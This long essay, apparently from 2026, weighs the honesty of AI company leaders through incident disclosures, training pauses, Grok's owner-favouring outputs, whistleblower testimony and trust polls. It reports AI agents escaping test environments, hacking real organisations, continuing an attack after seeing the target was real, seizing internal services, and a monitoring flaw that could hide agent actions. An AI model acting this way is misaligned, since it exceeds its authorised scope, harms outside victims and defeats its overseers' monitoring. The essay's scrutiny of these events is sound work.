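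OpenAI has been faster since then. Kwon said that it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He credited real-time monitoring of its training runs, and said the company now notifies people even when it doesn't fully understand what has happened. OpenAI cut the delay from four weeks to two days under the same chief executive, so the improvement evidently didn't require a change of leader.

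Anthropic was the quickest to report break-ins that nobody else had noticed. It found them on a Friday, wrote to the three organisations on the Monday and published a post about them on the Thursday. In the post it volunteered the embarrassing detail that one of its models had continued an attack after working out that the target was real. It also listed the ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage, and described its own as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to do what their developers intend. That may be fair, but Anthropic was judging its own conduct, and when it published the post it was still discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

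When Gemini hacked three companies during testing, Google told the companies but not the public. Google thought the incidents didn't warrant an announcement because they had caused no harm and the model had stopped after identifying the systems as real, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. A spokesperson said Google had also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

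Google stayed silent for about seven weeks after Irregular's notice and confirmed the story only after a newspaper had it. Its position would be reasonable for an ordinary software fault, where the people who most need to know are the ones affected. But by the end of August three of its rivals had announced similar break-ins, and it would have helped governments deciding whether the industry needed new rules to know that a fourth developer had the same problem. Google's silence is the clearest lack of candour towards the public in this group of cases, while OpenAI's delay over Medicare is the worst known treatment of a victim. Too little is known about Meta's case to judge it on either count.

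The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of its carelessness, because a company that looks harder will find more. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI was then spending over $500,000 a day searching for such activity. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-ins at Australian government websites.

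On 16 September OpenAI published a policy on disclosing misalignment incidents, along with six older cases. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. Under the new policy, OpenAI's safety leaders decide which reports need further investigation, so outsiders still depend on their judgement.

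### Warnings before the break-in

The accident claim covers what companies did before anyone was harmed as well as what they admitted afterwards. OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July other staff found that agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's internal services. The staff repaired it, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later, in the same week that the attack on Hugging Face began.

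These dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, in which the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

By OpenAI's account, the people who led its response on 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. If so, Altman could have been honest and still known nothing about the danger. But *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to the article's opening, which is reproduced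 in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

The employees are unnamed, but the reporters saw the messages, which makes the account stronger than one based on memory alone. If it is accurate, it is the best evidence from these incidents for the accident claim, because executives heard a relevant warning and put the schedule first. It doesn't show that they expected anything like the attack that followed. It also gives some support to the opposing view, because the executives cited pressure to release.

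Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, concluded that OpenAI's management should be replaced. It is unclear how much that would have helped. Anthropic and Google also let models break into real companies, and neither seems to have noticed for at least two months. Anthropic says it would have helped to check for internet access before the tests and monitor them live. Sabin reported that a source told Axios the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Developers under four very different chief executives were running dangerous tests with too little supervision, so a successor hired from a rival would probably have brought the same habits.

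A more careful leader might still have made a difference at OpenAI. The other developers' known cases involved internet access left open by mistake, but OpenAI's staff had seen its agents getting around restrictions and carried on testing. A chief executive could have given a standing order to stop any test in which an agent got around restrictions. That order would have needed no new technology, and it would probably have spared Hugging Face.

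The harm was limited, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. OpenAI itself called the episode a "warning shot", and a company that loses control of its test systems for more than a week could have much worse accidents if its next model is more capable.

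### Why companies paused

Telling the truth about an accident is a fairly small sacrifice for a company compared with stopping work. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, even though a delay of weeks matters in the AI race.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. In August it said it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

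On 20 September another OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet during training. The company again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October. Meanwhile, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of trouble in its review. It said in a 31 August post that it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

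Fear of legal consequences could explain much of this. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, other states told it to preserve documents, and Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach was illegal. The first pause came before the subpoena, but a competent lawyer would have seen the legal risk in July. If OpenAI had kept running the same tests and its agents had attacked someone else, a court could have found the company reckless.

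A fear of lawsuits is less consistent with OpenAI's decision to publish a long report on the warnings it had missed, since any plaintiff could quote it. But even a purely selfish company can benefit from disclosure. Suppose it loses 1 unit if it discloses a breach, and 10 if it hides the breach and is found out. It will then disclose whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%. OpenAI's chance was surely higher than that, because hundreds of people may have known parts of the story and Hugging Face had its own records of the attack.

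Concern for reputation explains the timing rather well. OpenAI suspended its tests for two days in early July, when only its staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service. Once the public knew, it stopped its largest training runs for weeks. A conscientious company might also have reacted more strongly the second time, since by then it had far better evidence of danger. But it would have been more impressive if OpenAI had paused for longer in early July, before the public knew.

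The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for an act of conscience, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and the model had not harmed anyone outside. But it is weak evidence at best. The decision became public eight days after another escape, while legislators in several countries were asking questions, and a cynical executive might well have made the same choice. If a conscientious leader would have shelved the model 90% of the time in those circumstances, and a self-interested one 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. Someone who was 50% confident that OpenAI's leaders are conscientious should then become about 56% confident.

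None of these pauses required a company to give up its competitive position. OpenAI resumed after some weeks, and apparently Anthropic did too. A leader who held back a finished model for a year while rivals sold theirs, with no scandal forcing the decision, would give much stronger evidence of being willing to give up power.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. It had AI agents try to break out of the new restrictions, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and the research group Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards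 on its products, but the reviewers said they had not verified this.

The incidents, and the public embarrassment they caused, seem to have led OpenAI to put more computing power into alignment. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that the share devoted to improving alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". If that figure is accurate, it is probably more computing power than the fifth of its 2023 capacity that OpenAI promised its superalignment team. Former staff say OpenAI never delivered what it promised. Kwon's figure may cover a broader range of work, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

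### Grok and its owner

This evidence concerns care and candour, and has little bearing on whether anyone would use AI to seize power. An aspiring dictator would want to stop his AI systems from acting on their own at least as much as a trustworthy leader would, since he would need them to obey him. Both are therefore about equally likely to contain their systems well and to accept the pauses this requires. The break-ins didn't give any executive more power, and the Australian medical statistics would have been of little use to any of them.

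The best-documented cases of an owner's influence over what a deployed model tells its users involve Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers questions on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025 users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without approval, that the company had reversed it and that Musk had not been involved.

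On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Musk, who was born there, had often made similar claims. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process in the early hours and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, tighten the review and set up round-the-clock monitoring. It did not name the person, and there is no public evidence that Musk ordered the change or knew about it.

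In July 2025, users and journalists noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on controversial subjects such as the war in Gaza. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in Grok's instructions that called for it. He suspected that the model had inferred that Musk's opinion counted because his company, xAI, had built it. xAI gave much the same explanation and told the model to reach its own conclusions. That November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, among other compliments. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated Grok.

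All four incidents favoured Musk politically. If they were unrelated, some would probably have embarrassed him or favoured his opponents. But they could have happened without an order from him. Staff who want to please an owner can guess what he would like, and a model trained on the public internet can learn who owns it. Musk had also made his wishes clear. In June 2025, when Grok said that political violence from the right had been more frequent since 2016, he called the answer a "major fail" and wrote that he was "working on it".

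The May incident is evidence of negligence whoever was responsible. By xAI's own account, one person could change what a chatbot told millions of people, and the company's review process didn't prevent it. Another unapproved change had embarrassed the company three months earlier. Someone with worse intentions could have used the same weakness to make a less noticeable change.

It is much weaker evidence that Musk would seize power if he could. Newspaper owners have pushed their opinions on readers for centuries, and very few have attempted a coup. The Grok episodes also differ from a secret loyalty in that users spotted them quickly, in some cases because Grok displayed its searches. Anyone planning to rely on a secret loyalty would avoid one so easy to notice.

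Other controllers shape their models' answers too. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's models avoid questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. This influence comes from a government and is more systematic than anything documented at xAI. Anthropic publishes a long statement of the values it wants its model Claude to have, including an instruction to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic itself. Readers can judge those values for themselves, but published instructions, whether Anthropic's or xAI's, don't reveal everything a company has trained a model to do, so they can't rule out a hidden loyalty.

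## Accusations and warnings from insiders and rivals

A company's own staff are the people most likely to know if it has trained a hidden loyalty into its models or left a bad test result out of a report, but they could lose their salaries, shares and friends by saying so. Competitors have more reason to talk but usually know less. Much of what the public hears about the people who control AI comes from these two groups, so it helps to have a way to discount their claims without ignoring them.

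### How to weigh an interested witness

Four questions are useful.

- How does the speaker know? An engineer who ran a test knows its result, but she may only be guessing why her boss ignored it.
- What does the speaker gain or lose? An accusation that costs the accuser her job is stronger evidence than one that helps her sell something, because fewer people would make it falsely.
- Did other witnesses reach the same view separately, or did they hear it from one another?
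- Can anyone check it? Anyone with a copy of a contract can check a claim about its wording, but nobody can look up a motive.

These numbers are invented to show how much the answers matter. Suppose you think a chief executive is as likely as not to be misleading his board about safety, and a rival accuses him of it. If the rival would make that accusation 60% of the time when it is true and 50% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. If an insider with a career to lose would make it 3% of the time when it is true and 1% when it is false, the ratio for her accusation is 3.

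| Evidence | Odds that he misleads the board | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A rival's accusation | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| One insider's accusation | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three insiders who reached the same view independently | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| One insider, and two more who joined in after hearing her | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |
| Three insiders who all repeat one colleague's story | 3 to 1 | 75% |

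The fifth row assumes that each of the two later insiders would back the first 80% of the time if she was right and 60% of the time if she was wrong, perhaps out of friendship. Each then has a ratio of only 1.33. In the last row, the second and third insiders add no evidence, however honest they are.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Several safety researchers besides Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

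That May, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although this could have cost him $2 million, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. They don't prove that he lied, because he may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI told current and former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, whatever they had signed.

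The documents are strong evidence of how OpenAI treated potential critics because they don't depend on a former employee's word. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also contained promises not to criticise the company. He said that people who had signed them were free to disclose that and to raise concerns about safety.

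Such terms affect how much we can learn from silence. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, each of whom has a 0.3% chance of speaking out if the leaders are hiding a danger and a 0.1% chance if they aren't. Three people speak out independently. Each was three times as likely to do so if the leaders are hiding a danger, which would again give odds of 27 to 1. But the other 997 were free to speak and kept quiet, which is more likely if there is nothing to hide. Counting their silence cuts the odds to about 3.7 to 1.

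Now suppose that the threat of losing shares makes everyone ten times less likely to speak. If the leaders are hiding a danger, the chance that nobody says anything rises from 5% to 74%, so silence is almost worthless as evidence. If three people speak anyway, the odds are about 22 to 1 that the leaders are hiding a danger. The threat therefore makes the company's critics more credible, but there are also likely to be fewer of them.

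On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The letter asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed out that it had an anonymous hotline for staff.

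The signatories didn't accuse anyone of a particular deception, and they had agreed on the text together, so the letter is closer to one account than to 13 independent ones. Their most useful point was that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried the signatories was legal.

### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53 has partly closed that gap. It bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or punishing them for doing so, even if the danger breaks no other law. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

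SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the authority to act. It does not cover a tester who tells a newspaper about a hidden danger.

Federal protection is patchier. It covers people who report securities violations, and in July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged such reports. Employees of publicly traded companies have further protection if they report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic recently became publicly traded, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Hiding a dangerous test result from investors might count as fraud, but relying on that would be risky for an employee. In May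 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect people who report serious dangers from AI, even when no crime is involved.

The European Union's rules are more generous in one respect. Its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, and it covers contractors and former staff. It protects people who go to the press if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities have failed to act on a report. But it covers only breaches of EU law and is most useful to people who work in the EU. Many of those who know most about frontier systems work in California, and Google DeepMind is based in London.

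The testimony that reaches the public is therefore more likely to come from people with general worries and no secrets to reveal, who can post online. People with evidence of a specific danger have good legal reasons to take it to an official in private.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people had viewed the post by the next day. Many people called him a whistleblower, but he rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

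According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon said he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also accused, so he wasn't obviously trying to profit.

He is a much better witness for some of his claims than for others. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who choose sensible phrases for the press express fear in private. He was in a position to know this because he had worked with such people for three years.

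Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said publicly that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A serving manager could more easily have said nothing, so this is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

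Coxon's charge that the companies are irresponsible is weaker as testimony because it rests on a prediction. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Readers can make the same prediction from the models of competition.

Coxon's account is mainly evidence that incentives matter. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, worked under both Altman and Amodei, and reached the same verdict on both companies. According to Stanciuc's summary, he said researchers see the danger but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. The Hindustan Times profile reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, while Jensen Huang admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

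Critics soon questioned Coxon's independence. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety groups and has invested in Anthropic. Three prominent safety advocates shared his post within 15 minutes. The article also quotes a commentator who says Coxon spent less than two months at Anthropic, not four.

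When a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with third parties on going public, Coxon said, "Not at all." The technology publication Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had been booking interviews for him, and said it had seen an email from the firm. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately replied to its questions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety. If the report is right, his answer on television was incomplete at best, which counts against his candour. But a publicist's involvement doesn't make his claim less true, and Hubinger has confirmed the part of it that depended on Coxon's word.

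An argument by Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, gives a more serious reason to discount Coxon's warning. Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, believes that Coxon's fear is sincere but began long before he joined the industry. If so, Coxon might have issued much the same warning whatever he saw at work, and his resignation is weak evidence about what goes on inside the two companies.

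### What rivals say about each other

Musk and Altman have accused each other of dishonesty in court and in public. In August 2025 Musk complained that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place in its App Store. Altman replied that he had heard allegations that Musk manipulated X to help his own companies and harm his competitors. Musk called Altman a liar and pointed out that Altman's post had three million views.

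A rival's accusation is most useful as a tip about what to investigate. Altman was repeating hearsay about a competitor who was suing him, so his word is almost no evidence. But in February 2023 the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers at the company had altered its system so that far more people saw Musk's posts. That report is some evidence for part of Altman's accusation, independent of his word. Musk's complaint about Apple was also easy to check, and it was wrong, because DeepSeek's app had reached first place that January.

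Amodei made a longer list of accusations in a 1,600-word memo attacking OpenAI. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon said it would label the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Within hours Amodei sent the memo to his staff, and it leaked the following week. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* describes it in detail.

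| Amodei's claim | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and left room for surveillance | OpenAI soon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from other companies |
| OpenAI's safeguards were perhaps "20% real and 80% safety theater" | Models often can't tell where data came from or whether a human is supervising, but the percentages are a guess |
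| OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated a lot to Trump | He and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a pro-Trump group |
| Altman was trying to make it easier for the government to punish Anthropic | An OpenAI policy official said the company was working to get the "supply chain risk" label removed |

*Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the memo also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the agreement "rushed". Those concessions support Amodei's criticism of the contract but not his claims about Altman's motives, because an honest person in a hurry could have signed the same contract. OpenAI's effort to get the label lifted from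 Anthropic counts against the most sinister of those claims, since OpenAI stood to gain customers if the label stayed.

On 5 March, Amodei apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), saying that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was out of date. He didn't withdraw any particular claim. He was trying to restart talks with the Pentagon at the time, and his investors wanted calm, so he had reason to apologise even if he still believed all of it. Altman replied only indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

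The memo is fairly good evidence that Amodei distrusts Altman, though a leader writing to more than 2,000 people has to expect a leak. Amodei was a poor witness to what Altman intended, because he had just lost a large customer to Altman and told his staff in the same memo that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes".

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

David Sacks more broadly accuses AI companies of exaggerating danger to get rules that suit them. In May 2025 he said that superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic had hyped them beyond the evidence and had an agenda, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to control.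 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said that simple rules could exempt start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks told them to "go ahead". In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argued that their companies already dominate the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission or an exemption from competition law. He added that caution was good business because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could lead to huge legal claims.

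Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how capture might work. Audits are a fixed cost, so they burden small companies more than large ones. A hypothetical $20 million audit would cost Anthropic about a thousandth of its annual revenue at its March 2026 rate, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Sacks's critics say he has interests of his own. According to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*, his venture fund has invested in an AI start-up that serves government contractors, although he says he and the fund have sold most of their AI holdings.

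Others think the warnings are a distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his view, AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks.

Alexander replied in October 2026 that all such stories are "clearly false" and gave three reasons. He isn't neutral either, because he has written about AI risk for years and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, one of the people he cites.

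His first reason is that experts with no stake in AI companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of researchers and two pioneers of the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google for a decade until he quit in 2023. But Hinton has kept up his warnings since leaving, and Yann LeCun, the third pioneer Alexander mentions, runs an AI company and isn't worried. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies invented the danger.

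Bengio's fears are a poor answer to Sacks, who grants that the risks are real, because they cannot show why Anthropic wants a particular law. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar case in 1983. Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws kept their competitors closed. The Baptists' sincerity was not evidence of the bootleggers' motives.

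The second reason is that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI began, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

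This is the best of the three. Amodei's fear is very unlikely to be an invention, because nobody in 2013 was preparing to capture the regulators of a company that would not exist until 2021. His proposals may still be self-interested, since people with sincere fears can prefer the remedy that suits them. Altman's proposals have changed. He asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In between, OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. That record doesn't look like a steady campaign for regulation, whether sincere or cynical.

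Alexander's third reason is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", and he has a point. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* notes that a sophisticated capture strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. Townhall's suggestion that Anthropic's backers promoted Coxon has a similar problem. Coxon attacked Anthropic a month before its planned share sale, and Townhall itself says the company was going to list public backlash against AI as a risk to investors. But companies sometimes follow foolish strategies, and this one has not obviously failed. According to Hot Air, a hostile source, the sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

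A better test is whether the company supports rules that would help safety but hurt its own business. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Townhall complains that Amodei did not mention product liability in his September essay. Such liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more than a small rival. But on 30 November Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and he reportedly wants the government to be able to block companies from training dangerous models or using them internally. Those rules would bind the leading companies first and could give slower rivals time to catch up. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, roughly as Sacks had challenged him to do. The delay is short, and the evidence for it is Anthropic's own statement.

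The warnings are probably sincere, though self-interest may have influenced the choice of remedies. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But sincerity is not much of a defence, and Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried and thinks this makes the company hypocritical, because its building AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. If the leaders believe their warnings, they are being honest about a danger they are helping to create, and the public has to decide whether to trust their judgement that they should continue.

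## Surveys of trust and the effects of distrust

Most Americans don't trust the people who run AI companies, and pollsters got similar answers throughout 2026 however they worded the question. The largest poll, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly survey with Bentley University, covers businesses of every kind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) specifically covers the leaders of AI companies. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, covers what the companies do to prevent harm.

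| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | How much confidence people have in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 25% some, 59% not too much or none |
| Pew Research Center | The same | How much confidence they have in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | 5% a great deal or quite a bit, 20% some, 67% not too much or none |
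| Gallup | Published July 2026, US adults | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% a lot or some |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | How much they trust the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 29% not so much, 45% none at all |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |

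Trust had been rising until 2026. Gallup measured it at 21% in 2023 and at 31% in a May 2025 survey of 3,007 adults. Since then, trust has fallen most sharply among people under 30, from 30% to 20%.

### What the polls measure

These polls measure distrust of AI leaders, but the misuse and accident claims depend on whether the leaders deserve it, which few respondents can know much about. Only 6% of Pew's sample had ever used Anthropic's Claude, and even a daily user can't see what a company did with a bad test result. Pew finished its interviews before Musk's trial and the summer's break-ins. Quinnipiac found more distrust in September, after those events, but the difference may not be due to them because the two pollsters asked different questions.

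Trust doesn't seem to follow conduct very closely. Between 2024 and 2025, trust rose in Gallup's survey while developers' average score on the transparency index fell. The score fell partly because the test became harder, though, and Gallup's respondents may have been thinking of companies that use AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, rather than the developers that the index scores.

Politics affects the answers too. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in AI companies in 2024. By 2026 the Republican figure had fallen to 53% and the Democratic one had risen to 65%, which left the total at 59%. Both parties were judging the same companies, so the companies' conduct alone can't explain why they moved apart. Views of the government, where Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president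 in the meantime, changed more. Distrust of its ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

Many Americans also distrust institutions in general. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust to use AI responsibly, the share of respondents who trust a group minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14, ahead of large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and social media (−23). Respondents gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends. Trust varies a good deal between countries. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% of Singaporeans.

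These patterns suggest that most Americans would say they distrust AI executives whether or not the executives were honest. If so, the polls provide little evidence about whether Altman or Amodei is honest, though they are a good guide to how the public will receive a proposal from either man.

### What researchers fear

AI researchers understand the technology better, though most of them can't see what happens inside the companies either. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports a survey from December 2024. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading venues, and 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, and the sample probably contains too few people from frontier developers, who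 publish less than they used to.

Between 69% and 72% of the researchers had substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian regimes using AI to control their people, about growing inequality, and about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% had that much concern about a powerful AI with the wrong goals. The public leaned the same way in a Quinnipiac poll, with 52% more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more worried about AI agents doing so on their own.

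The survey supports taking misuse seriously, but it doesn't show that respondents distrust the companies. In the 2023 edition, as quoted by TIME (2024), the question about control of the population concerned "authoritarian rulers", a phrase that brings to mind heads of state rather than executives at companies like Anthropic.

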